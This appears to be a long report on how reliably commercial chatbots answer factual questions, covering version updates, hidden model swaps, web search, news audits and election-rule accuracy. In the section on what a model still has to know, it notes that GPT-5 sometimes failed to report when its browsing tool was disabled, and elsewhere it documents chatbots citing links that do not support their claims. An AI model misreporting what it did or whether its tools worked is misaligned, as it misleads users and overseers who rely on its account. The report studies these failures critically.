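A different prompt may bring back the right answer if only the model's behavior has changed, but not if the model has lost the fact. Someone who asks the old question in the old words gets a wrong answer either way, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the two cases can look much the same to users. The developer Simon Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had become weaker but thought that OpenAI's lack of release notes might matter more, since nobody can build dependable software on a model that changes in undocumented ways.

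### How often do commercial models lose correct answers?

No published study appears to report a commercial model's negative flip rate (the share of questions that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) on short closed-book factual questions, such as those in SimpleQA. The nearest evidence comes from other tasks or gives only a range.

In the 2023 study, GPT-4's accuracy on questions from the US medical licensing exam fell from 86.6 to 82.4 percent between March and June, and 12.2 percent of its answers changed. Answers that went from right to wrong must make up at least 4.2 points of that 12.2, to account for the fall in accuracy, and at most 8.2, because every further loss would need a matching gain. The negative flip rate, the share of March's right answers that were wrong in June, was therefore between about 5 and 9 percent. Some of that may be noise, since GPT-3.5 gave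 different answers to 2.8 to 7.0 percent of survey questions when Chen and colleagues ran the same version twice.

SimpleQA scores give a much looser limit. GPT-5's accuracy on the test fell from 46 to 44 percent after OpenAI's October 2025 update. If the drop was real, the new version no longer answered correctly at least 4 percent of the questions the old one got right. The share could be much higher, with the losses partly offset by correct answers to questions the old version had missed.

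*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports flip rates for commercial models on a different task, judging whether a document is relevant to a search. GPT-5 mini got wrong 28.0 percent of the judgments that GPT-4o mini had got right with one set of instructions, and 11.5 percent with another. With the first set, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite got wrong 5.7 percent of the judgments that 3.1 Flash Lite had got right. The flip rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the update, and some of the loss can come from keeping instructions that suited the old model.

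*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) has the most careful design so far. It covers three upgrades in the sequence from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model answered each of 900 questions 50 times, and the study compares the changes between versions with the changes expected from chance alone. The questions cover graduate-level knowledge, olympiad mathematics and following instructions, so even this study does not measure plain recall.

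Medical researchers have also repeated questions across versions, on a smaller scale. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* tested chatbots on 12 cases in April 2024 and again in March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven cases, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four, sometimes towards the medical guidelines and sometimes away from them. Each chatbot gave only one answer per case each time, so we can't tell how many of these changes were noise. *A multi-model longitudinal assessment of ChatGPT performance on medical residency examinations* used 1,041 questions, which GPT-4 answered in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2024. But the later models in that study, such as o3, got only the questions that both earlier models had missed, so their results can't show whether they would get wrong any questions the earlier models had answered correctly.

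OpenAI's test of user-reported errors has the same limit. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took conversations in which users had flagged a factual mistake by an earlier model, then measured whether Astra's reply contained any error and whether it repeated the reported mistake. Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to repeat the reported mistake, especially at the fastest settings, where a model does little reasoning. But every conversation in the test starts from a mistake, so the test can't show how often Astra gets wrong what an earlier model got right. Measuring that would require a test that starts from answers someone had checked and found correct.

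### Changes that users can't see

All these comparisons assume that the tester knows when the version changed, but users often don't. From August 2026, "GPT-5.6 Sol" was the name of the August version in ChatGPT and the July version in Codex, so someone who used Codex to check an answer from ChatGPT would have been asking a different model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that the August version replaced, had also been updated in June without a change of name.

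OpenAI announced the August change. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, looked for unannounced changes. Twice a day for 30 days from 13 September 2026, Vasilyev asked chatbots from Anthropic, Google and Mistral, through their ordinary chat windows, to rate 40 presidential actions and 15 hypothetical reforms.

Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026 as its knowledge cutoff, but on six days in September it gave August 2026. On those days its comments were 16 percent longer, and it rated the reforms as less contested. On 22 September, in the middle of this period, the cutoff, comments and ratings all returned to normal for the day. Vasilyev infers that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name. A model's report of its own cutoff is unreliable, but the reported cutoff, length and ratings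 are unlikely to have shifted together by chance.

Such a switch could change a factual answer. If the August cutoff was genuine, Sonnet 5's training data on 21 September could have included Marta Ellingsen's takeover of the Tarnholt institute in June. The data for the January version, which was back on 22 September, could only have shown Jonas Reuter as its head. A user who asked on both days who ran the institute could have received a correct answer and then an outdated one from a model with the same name.

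Vasilyev found two more changes. When Mistral moved the account to a new interface, the chatbot's comments became three to four times longer and its stated confidence fell. Claude Opus 5 gave unusually neutral ratings on five days in the week before Anthropic released its successor, and this time its reported cutoff did not change. Vasilyev chose those five days after seeing the data, but comparing all the days before the release with all the days after it also showed a difference. The study measured judgments, so it doesn't show whether the models lost any facts.

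An earlier study, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025), found similar sudden changes. The researchers put a fixed set of questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024 and measured how much the wording of the answers changed. GPT-4o's answers shifted on 2 October, when the name "gpt-4o" began to point to a newer version. Several Claude and GPT models shifted together on 3 September, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

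The September shift may have come from the researchers' own software. They had requested fixed, dated versions of two of the Claude models, and it would be strange for Anthropic and OpenAI to change their models on the same day. Cen and colleagues also switched to a different Perplexity model on 3 September, so they were evidently editing their setup around then. This is a guess, but the possibility is why testers have to log changes to their own software as well as the models.

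A named version's answers can also stay mostly the same for weeks. Żatuchin (2026), in *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers*, asked Gemini 3.1 Pro the same 54 shopping questions in several rounds and recorded which brands it named. Of the brands it had always or never named for a given question, 97.5 percent kept that pattern eight hours later, and about 95 percent kept it over gaps of three to four weeks. None switched between always and never being named. About half of the small change over weeks had already appeared after eight hours. Żatuchin did not check whether the answers were accurate.

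### Why would an update lose a fact?

Experiments support some explanations for why a new version gets a question wrong that the old one got right, but most of the experiments used small models or deliberate edits. When a new version of a commercial model gets a particular question wrong, outsiders can usually only guess why, because they don't know what the company changed.

Training a model on new facts can make it worse at recalling old ones. Gekhman and colleagues found that PaLM 2 made more errors on other questions after learning unfamiliar facts. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) tests whether such errors spread through linked facts. After training a new fact into a model, the researchers retest facts between one and five links away that the model had previously got right. They also ask 50 unrelated questions to check whether the model has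 got worse overall. Changes to well-known facts spread more errors. If commercial updates work the same way, which is conjecture, teaching a model about a government's new prime minister could disrupt its older knowledge of that government's ministries.

An update can also leave the old fact in place beside the new one. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), models trained on a changed fact gave the new answer to open questions, but accepted both the new and old answers when asked to verify statements. Such a model would name Ellingsen when asked who directs the institute, but would also agree that Reuter directs it. Part of the reason may be that news usually reports the new fact without saying that the old one is no longer true.

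A new version can also lose correct answers without losing the underlying facts. Post-training can make a model abstain more, answer more briefly or stop reasoning before it answers, as the June 2023 GPT-4 did. The fact may still be in the weights, and asking the model to reason step by step or give its best guess may recover it.

A new version that was pretrained from scratch may lose facts for a different reason. It does not build on what the old model learned, and the company may have trained it on a different selection of text. A fact that appeared on two web pages in the old data might appear on none in the new. Rare facts, including most facts about small institutions, are probably the most likely to be lost this way. Flips cluster on answers that the old model was unsure of, which fits this explanation but does not prove it, since unsure answers also include lucky guesses.

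### How to test an update

Software engineers use regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after every change to a program to make sure that it still does what it did before. An organisation that depends on a model's factual answers can do the same with a fixed set of questions. Most of the questions should be ones that the old version gets right, because only those can reveal a loss. They should also come from the organisation's own work, because a general benchmark can omit subjects the organisation needs, as MMLU-Pro omits the local election office.

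The answer key needs dates. For the Tarnholt institute, it might look like this:

| Question | Answer | True from | True until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who directs the institute? | Jonas Reuter | before 2026 | June 2026 |
| Who directs the institute? | Marta Ellingsen | June 2026 | now |
| When did the institute open? | 1952 | always | always |

Without the dates, a new version that correctly names Ellingsen would count as a negative flip against a key from May. If the old version named Reuter in May and the new one names Reuter in July, a correct answer has become wrong, but the update didn't cause it. The tester can avoid both problems by asking both versions the questions on the same day and grading them with the same key. A separate score for facts that don't change, such as the founding year, shows whether the new version gets facts wrong that the old one got right. Questions should also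 come in more than one form, including "Does Jonas Reuter direct the institute?", to catch a model that accepts both names.

Next, the tester has to pin the versions by requesting each one by an exact, dated identifier, because the company can point a general name at a newer model. This is often possible through a developer interface but rarely in a chat window. A chat user can only record the date, product and settings, and repeat a few control questions whose answers should never change. Cen and colleagues included such questions for this purpose. Old versions also disappear, so the tester should save plenty of answers from the old version while it is available. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2023 that OpenAI kept its dated versions for only a few months.

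Each version then answers every question several times, with the same prompt, temperature and search setting. Alternating between versions helps because a fault in the service or the tester's software then affects both. Comparing the old version's answers with each other gives the noise floor. Suppose the negative flip rate is 9 percent between single answers from the old and new versions, and 7 percent between two answers from the old version. Most of the 9 percent is then ordinary variation. If the second figure were 1 percent, most of the flips would come from the change of version.

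A tester can save money by asking every question ten times, then asking only the suspicious ones another 50 times or more. The second test must leave out the first ten answers, because they are what made those questions look suspicious. Cen and colleagues made about 2.5 million requests to OpenAI's models for $17,222, credits included, or about 0.7 cents per short answer. At that price, asking two versions 1,000 questions ten times each would cost about $140.

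The same grader should mark both versions, since changing graders can itself produce flips. Correct answers that became abstentions should be counted separately. The overall rate shouldn't be the only criterion. An election office might accept a negative flip rate of 3 percent on questions about its history, but no confirmed flips on the voter registration deadline.

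## Does web search make the answers reliable?

A model that never learned a fact, or lost it in an update, may still be able to look it up. ChatGPT has web browsing on by default, as OpenAI noted when it released GPT-5, but many programs that use the same models through the developer interface don't use it. Search makes answers about obscure subjects much more accurate, but it also adds several new ways for an answer to go wrong.

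### From question to citation

A model with a search tool can write a search request instead of an answer. Software sends the search terms to a search engine and adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there. It may open some of the pages, search again or start answering. The model writes any citations by predicting text, as it does the rest of the answer.

Most of the examples in the table come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). For this study, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, had journalists check chatbots' answers about the news.

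| Step | Possible error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to search | The model answers from memory when it should look | Gemini denied that NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, and cited nothing. Two had spent nine months there instead of eight days. |
| Writing the query | The search terms fit something else | A search for "Tarnholt institute director" brings up the Institute for Rural Studies. |
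| Choosing sources | The page is old, satirical or unreliable | Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Its source was a BBC article from 2006. |
| Reading them | The answer misstates the page | Gemini described US tariffs on "fentanyl-related items". The White House page it cited called them a punishment for not acting against fentanyl trafficking. |
| Composing the answer | The parts do not fit together | Copilot named Francis as the current pope and also gave the date of his death. |
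| Citing | The link does not contain the claim | ChatGPT's link for a statement about Pope Francis led to an encyclopedia article about a Finnish broadcaster. |

It is often hard to tell from the answer which step failed. Gemini's missing citation suggests that it never searched for the astronauts, but it may have searched and not used the results. Perplexity answered that the Portuguese broadcaster RTP had no information on why people hate Tesla, although RTP had published articles about it. Either a badly chosen query or a search engine that missed the articles could explain that error.

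Some questions take several searches, and an early mistake can spoil the later ones. *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a set of tests from Google, includes a question about the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*. A model has to identify the creator, find the films he wrote and compare their dates. On questions like this, GPT-5 averaged 4.3 searches and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.4. A model can sometimes recover from a bad first query by searching again.

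### How much does search help?

OpenAI tested GPT-5 and older models with browsing on and off. It used FActScore's biography prompts and LongFact's prompts, which cover either broad concepts or particular objects, such as people and places. o3 graded the answers by checking their claims on the web. The table gives the share of claims that were wrong, taken from OpenAI's charts for the two settings.

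| Model | LongFact, concepts (off → on) | LongFact, objects (off → on) | FActScore (off → on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 1.1% → 0.7% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| GPT-5, smallest reasoning version | 0.9% → 0.9% | 3.1% → 1.9% | 7.8% → 2.1% |
| o3 | 5.9% → 4.5% | 7.9% → 5.1% | 24.2% → 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% → 3.1% | 9.6% → 4.1% | 37.7% → 5.1% |

Browsing helped most with biographies, where it removed about three quarters of the errors made by GPT-5 and o3. This would be expected if models need search mainly for facts that few documents mention. Browsing helped much less on broad concepts, where o4-mini made more errors with browsing on.

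Search also made up for a small model's gaps in knowledge. Without search, o4-mini got far more biographical claims wrong than o3, but with search it got slightly fewer wrong. A better model helped more than search did, as GPT-5 without search had a lower error rate than o3 with search in all three tests.

The browsing figures may somewhat overstate accuracy, because the grader used the web too. If a model repeats a travel site's claim that the Tarnholt institute opened in 1911, a grader that finds the same site could mark the claim as true even if it is wrong.

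FACTS tests recall, search and faithfulness to a document separately. The recall test is closed-book and uses only questions that five open models all got wrong. In the search test, every model used the Brave search engine to answer 1,884 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could not answer from memory. The document test requires a long answer based only on a text that the user supplies. The table shows accuracy in December 2025. The fourth column, calculated from the published figures, leaves out abstentions.

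| Model | Closed-book | With search | Wrong with search | Faithful to document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | 84% | 12% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 64% | 24% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 78% | 13% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 43% | 62% | 25% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31% | 73% | 10% | 62% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16% | 68% | 10% | 58% |

The closed-book and search tests use different questions, so the difference between their scores does not measure the benefit of search. The paper does report one comparison on the same set of questions, which required two steps. Gemini models of the time answered 30 percent correctly without search and 38 percent with it. Those models were older than the ones in the table, but the small gain shows that a search tool helps little when a model uses it badly.

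Models have also quickly become better at using search. Google DeepMind (2025) calculates that from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, the error rate fell by 55 percent on the search test and 35 percent on the closed-book test. These reductions match the published accuracies only if abstentions count as errors.

The last column is the most sobering, because the models in that test already had the right document and the best score was still only 74 percent. The test is strict, however, since the document must support the whole answer. A long answer can fail because of one unsupported claim, even if the rest is faithful to the document.

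By March 2026, the top scores had risen by only about two points each. The Aggregate Digest's newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on search, with 85.6 percent, and on closed-book questions, with 78.9 percent. GPT-5.2 led on faithfulness to documents, with 76.2 percent. In another issue, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest overall average, 67.7 percent, but Gemini 3 Pro had averaged 68.8 percent in December, so the two sets of scores may not be strictly comparable. Both sets predate Gemini 4, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra.

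OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-5.2 imply that search halved the share of the model's answers that contained an error. Most of the company's 2026 results don't show how much of the accuracy comes from search.

### What journalists found in news answers

Search should help most with news, because the events are usually too recent to be in the training data. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions in 14 languages. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, added opinion and the separation of opinion from fact. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers.

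This figure includes problems other than factual errors. Significant accuracy problems affected 20 percent of answers, and all four chatbots were close to that rate. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 percent, but their rate varied widely between chatbots.

| Chatbot | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
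| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini gave no direct link in 42 percent of its answers. In 54 percent it made claims about its sources that were wrong or nobody could check, such as "according to CBC News" above five links to other organisations. The EBU suspects the wording of its questions contributed to this, because each one began with a request to use the broadcaster's material where possible. Gemini often responded by naming the broadcaster without using its material. People rarely phrase questions that way, so the 72 percent probably overstates how often ordinary users would have had this problem.

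The raters also had a stake in the results, since the broadcasters were judging how the chatbots treated their own journalism and want regulators to act. But many of the errors they list are easy to check. For example, 12 percent of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations had significant problems with those quotations. Perplexity attributed sentences to a trade union and to Birmingham City Council, but none of the sources it cited contained them.

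The subject made a large difference. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 47 percent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A search for a rising death toll brings up figures from different days, and the model has to identify the latest.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, and its own results improved between the two rounds. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 percent. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31 to 25 percent, which could be chance given 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. The BBC used paid versions of three of the products in the first round and free ones in the second, so better subscriptions can't explain the improvement.

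DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the German broadcaster's page on the study, says that the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still cited the October 2025 figures, which describe products that have since been replaced many times. ChatGPT, for instance, was running GPT-4o. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 10 percent of people used chatbots for news, up from 7 percent a year earlier.

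### False claims before and after a correction

Search can turn abstentions into errors. The EBU quotes a finding by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, that chatbots declined to answer 31 percent of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had adopted live web search. NewsGuard reported that their rate of false information nearly doubled over the same year. A chatbot that used to say it had no current information could now find a page and repeat it, even if the page was unreliable.

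A published correction should help, because web search can then find it. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about false claims and fake or mislabelled pictures before and after publishing its articles on them. It recorded 39 major errors over five months. OpenAI and Google objected to the test, and the 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate without the total number of questions.

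The charity's list of errors from after publication is much shorter, but five of its six entries are old mistakes that persisted. Two Gemini 2.5 models still accepted a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. ChatGPT had also accepted the picture at first, but it does not appear on the later list. Grok, which had earlier attributed an invented remark about Britain to Zohran Mamdani, later wrongly denied that he was the mayor of New York.

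Most of the cases involved images or videos. To use a correction, a chatbot has to recognise that the article it finds is about the image or video it was given, which is harder than matching a name or a date. The results are therefore weak evidence about text-only questions.

Chatbots did better in a test of written claims. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes how the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard turned false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia into questions. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than ordinary search engines to spread them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. These results may differ from Full Fact's partly because reporters have often already debunked well-known propaganda, while few reliable pages exist about a video that appeared yesterday.

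### True, supported and well sourced

A link makes an answer look checked, but the linked page may not support the answer, even if the answer is true. The page can also support a false answer, and even a generally reliable source may be wrong on a particular point. These four answers about the Tarnholt institute show how an answer can be true, be supported by its link or come from a reliable source without having all three properties.

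| Answer | Linked page | True? | Supported by the page? | Reliable source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1952." | The institute's history page, which gives 1952 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "It opened in 1952." | The institute's staff list, which gives no date | Yes | No | Yes |
| "It opened in 1911." | A travel site, which gives 1911 | No | Yes | No |
| "Jonas Reuter directs it." | The institute's annual report for 2025 | No | Yes | Yes, but out of date |

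Real answers fail in the same ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash falsely told Full Fact that the King had intervened in London's affairs, and it linked to fake news articles that supported the claim. A BBC article supported Copilot's statement about the Oxford vaccine trial, and most people would accept the BBC as a source, but the article was almost 20 years old.

The best-known study of this problem comes from law. In 2025, Varun Magesh and colleagues published a peer-reviewed test of research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that look up legal documents before answering. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. By that definition, the tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of questions, less often than GPT-4 did without such documents. One tool presented the "undue burden" test from a 1992 abortion case as current law, although the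 US Supreme Court had overruled that case in 2022.

The tools in that study date from 2024, so its rates are out of date. In a later experiment by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues, law students who used Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources, had about as many hallucinations in their work as students who used no AI.

A reader can check fairly easily whether a page supports a claim, because the check requires only the answer and the page. But *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links. A chatbot can therefore gain credibility from links that most users don't open. Perplexity once listed nine articles from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about the Gulf of Mexico, but it had referred to only three of them, and the others included a report on a mumps outbreak.

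### What a model still has to know

Search narrows the gap between models that differ widely in how well they answer from memory. Across the 15 models in the FACTS paper, scores ranged from 16 to 76 percent on closed-book questions, which models answer without search, but only from 60 to 84 percent on search questions. GPT-5 mini answered a quarter as many closed-book questions correctly as Gemini 2.5 Pro but scored four points higher on the search questions. That comparison is a little unfair to Gemini 2.5 Pro, since the researchers chose some of the search questions because earlier Gemini models had failed them.

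So a model doesn't need to remember obscure facts that it can look up. It does need enough general knowledge to choose good search terms, as Artificial Analysis argued with its example of "MCP". It also needs that knowledge to judge the results, because the search process itself doesn't mark pages as jokes. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a lewd joke from one of the broadcaster's satirical programmes as if it were news.

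What a model learned in training matters most when it affects whether the model searches, and an outdated answer can then be worse than none. An unfamiliar name may prompt a model to look it up. But a model whose training data end in April 2026 has good reason to be confident that Jonas Reuter directs the Tarnholt institute, so it may not search. In the EBU study, ChatGPT named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after both had left office, though those errors could also have come from old search results. In another answer, Gemini said it cited no source because Türkiye's status with the EU is widely known. That is reasonable for a fact that seldom changes, but not for the name of a minister.

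Even a small share of questions answered from memory can account for most of a chatbot's errors. Suppose a chatbot searches the web for 800 of 1,000 questions and gets 3 percent of those wrong, then answers the other 200 from memory and gets 20 percent wrong. It makes 24 errors with search and 40 without. Eliminating every error it makes with search would still leave 40, while searching for all 1,000 questions at the same 3 percent error rate would leave 30.

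Users can reduce this risk by explicitly asking for a search and checking the date of the page it finds. Developers can require a search for anything likely to change, such as who holds an office. The search still has to work, and the model has to report when it fails. GPT-5 sometimes didn't report this when OpenAI disabled its browsing tool.

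## How well do models answer questions about institutions?

People ask chatbots about institutions when they need to know, for example, a voter registration deadline or which court hears evictions. Some office has usually published the answer, but in tests during 2026, chatbots often got such questions wrong or left out something the user needed, even when they could search the web.

### What makes these questions hard

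Some facts about an institution never change, such as its founding year, and others rarely do, such as its legal form. Leaders, fees and deadlines do change, and a closed-book answer can't be newer than the training data. For facts that change at regular intervals, a rough estimate of how many closed-book answers have gone out of date is

share outdated ≈ months since the knowledge cutoff / months between changes

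GPT-6 Astra's cutoff is 30 April 2026, so in early December 2026 its information is about seven months old. If institutes change directors every five years, about 12 percent of them (7/60) have a director appointed after the cutoff. If they change their fees once a year, about 58 percent (7/12) have fees set after the cutoff. Founding years don't go out of date. These estimates assume that changes are spread evenly over the year, which isn't true of election rules, because a state can change a deadline for every voter on one day.

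The right answer also depends on where the user lives. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) notes that American registration deadlines and polling places vary by state, county or precinct. To answer "When is the deadline to register?", a model therefore has to ask for the state, list several deadlines or guess.

Models also confuse institutions because of their names. New York's Supreme Court is mainly a trial court, and the state's highest court is the Court of Appeals. A model that takes "Supreme Court" to mean the top court could tell a litigant that the court's rulings are final. The two Tarnholt institutes would be even easier to confuse by their initials, TIRR and TIRS.

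Small institutions also appear in few training documents, which makes facts about them hard for a model to recall. Search helps only if it finds the right page. On most subjects, an answer is more likely to be right when many pages agree on it, but a town's new parking fee might appear only on the town's own site while dozens of other pages still list last year's fee.

### The same questions every day for ten weeks

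Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026) tests for several of these problems. The charity's fact checkers and data scientists asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For this first report, they marked the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news story that appears to cover the same report, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

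Full Fact scores answers on five criteria. The last column applies them to an invented case, a chatbot that names the same director of the Tarnholt institute, Jonas Reuter, every day and links to the 2025 annual report.

| Criterion | What it asks | The Reuter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Are the claims accurate? | Fails |
| Transparency | Does the answer cite good sources and admit uncertainty? | Partly passes, since it has a source but no warning about the source's age |
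| Timeliness | Is the information current, and does the model recognise when it may not be? | Fails |
| Consistency | Is the answer materially the same over time and in other wordings? | Passes over time |
| Civic responsibility | Is the answer balanced, and does it avoid amplifying misinformation? | Hardly applies |

Chatbots answered many of the questions reliably and accurately, and none repeated the misinformation that the more sensitive questions were about. But some answers relied on policies or figures that had since changed, without warning that they might be out of date. Full Fact considers this most serious when the answer affects someone's rights or entitlements.

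Several chatbots also gave a single answer to questions on which the UK's four nations have different rules, as if one nation's rules applied in all of them. For example, England charges most working-age adults for prescriptions, while Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland don't. An answer that says "You pay a charge for each item" without mentioning England would therefore be right for most working-age adults in Leeds but would mislead readers in Cardiff.

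Chatbots were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, and one abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Daily testing is a good way to find such failures, because 70 daily tests will almost always catch an error that appears one day in ten. The weakness is that the set has only 22 questions, each making up 4.5 percent of it. Seventy answers to one question reveal very little about the others, so the results are better evidence of how chatbots fail than of how often they do.

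### Voting rules in ten American states

The US midterm elections of November 2026 prompted several larger studies that estimated how often models answer election questions correctly. de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested the default consumer models of six companies for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit that studies disinformation. For each of ten states, they wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading questions based on disputed claims. In June 2026 they asked each model every question once in English and once in Spanish, with web search available. This produced 2,400 responses, 1,800 of them to ordinary questions.

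The researchers compiled a full answer to every ordinary question from official sources. A language model then flagged possible problems in the responses, and seven analysts sorted them. In English, 71 percent were accurate and complete, 16 percent were incomplete or unclear, 6 percent were outdated and 6 percent were otherwise inaccurate. In Spanish, 55 percent were accurate and complete, and 18 percent were outdated or inaccurate.

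The table shows the share of accurate and complete responses. Figures marked "calc." come from the published English scores and the published drops.

| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 60–64% (calc.) |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 56% (calc.) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 50% (calc.) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |

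Each figure comes from 150 questions that the model answered once, so the bottom four models can't be ranked on their English results. Muse Spark's results are also less comparable, because the researchers queried it by hand through Meta's chat window but used developer interfaces for the other five models.

de la Fuente and colleagues estimate that 12 percent of the English responses could seriously mislead a voter, which counts only the outdated and inaccurate ones. That may be too low. They define an incomplete response as one that could lead to a rejected ballot, a missed deadline or a voter being turned away, although some of the omissions they describe were less serious.

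Three of the questions that models most often got wrong involved rules that had changed:

| State | What models wrote | Rule in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Voters have five business days after the election to confirm a signature that officials couldn't match | Five calendar days |
| Minnesota | The witness for an absentee ballot must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary | Any US citizen aged 18 or over can be the witness |
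| Pennsylvania | A wrong or missing date on the envelope can invalidate a mail ballot by itself | It can't, after a court ruling in 2025 |

Every model except Gemini gave Arizona's old deadline of five business days after the election, rather than the current five calendar days. This mistake could easily cause someone to lose their vote. After an election on Tuesday 3 November, the old deadline would fall on the following Tuesday, but the current one falls on Sunday.

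A shared mistake like this suggests that the current rule is hard to find. In Arizona, no model answered more than 70 percent of the questions accurately and completely, and the best and worst models were only 23 points apart. Scores ranged from 30 to 83 percent in Ohio and from 27 to 87 percent in North Carolina. The strongest models could evidently find and apply most of the rules in those two states, so the others' low scores there probably reflect weaknesses in those models.

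Models also left out rules that they could state when asked directly. Utah requires four digits of an identification number on mail ballots, but in 2026 officials could still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When asked about this rule, models mentioned the signature check in 10 of 12 responses. Only nine of 36 responses to three broader questions about voting by mail mentioned the digits, so a voter who had never heard of them would probably not have learned about them. Only four of those nine responses mentioned the signature check.

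Omissions also account for about 64 percent of the gap between English and Spanish. When asked "Can I vote by mail?", models gave a complete answer 77 percent of the time in English and 42 percent in Spanish. The Spanish responses were at least as long as the English ones, so the gap isn't due to shorter answers. Literal translation made some Spanish responses worse, for instance by confusing polling places with county election offices.

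Responses without any citation did especially badly, probably because the model had not searched. Only a third were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish were. But more links did not mean better answers, since the two most accurate models were GPT-5.5, which gave the fewest links, and Gemini, which gave the most. GPT-5.5 gave 867 links, 95 percent of them to government sites, and Gemini gave 2,648, 38 percent of them to government sites.

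The researchers chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or a history of controversy, so the error rates are probably higher than a national sample would show.

### What voters got in the autumn

Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports a much larger test for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. The consultancy Dewey Digital put questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, word for word, to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google Search's AI Overviews and AI Mode. By late October, it had collected 151,872 answers about voting rules and the candidates in 63 close races.

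In a sample of the October answers about voting logistics, 13.9 percent stated an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9 percent could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to the polls on the wrong day. Across all subjects, 5.1 percent of answers contained a clear factual error. Claude and Copilot together made about 75 percent of these errors. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

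Voting questions asked in Spanish got a refusal, an error message or no answer 32 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English. Only 15 percent of the citations to official sources in Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish.

Schaul and Duncan (2026) set a harder task in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*. For The Washington Post, they asked six chatbots to list the races and candidates for addresses in every US county, which produced more than 3,000 voter guides. 48 percent of the guides didn't name the address's congressional district, and 22 percent of those that did got it wrong, so only about 41 percent of all guides had the right district.

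ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode gave the wrong district least often, mainly because they usually gave no district at all. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ gave the wrong district for more than one address in five. Some errors came from websites that AI had apparently helped to write. ChatGPT put Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district because it relied on myvotega.com, which its owner called "a small beta site". He has since corrected the page.

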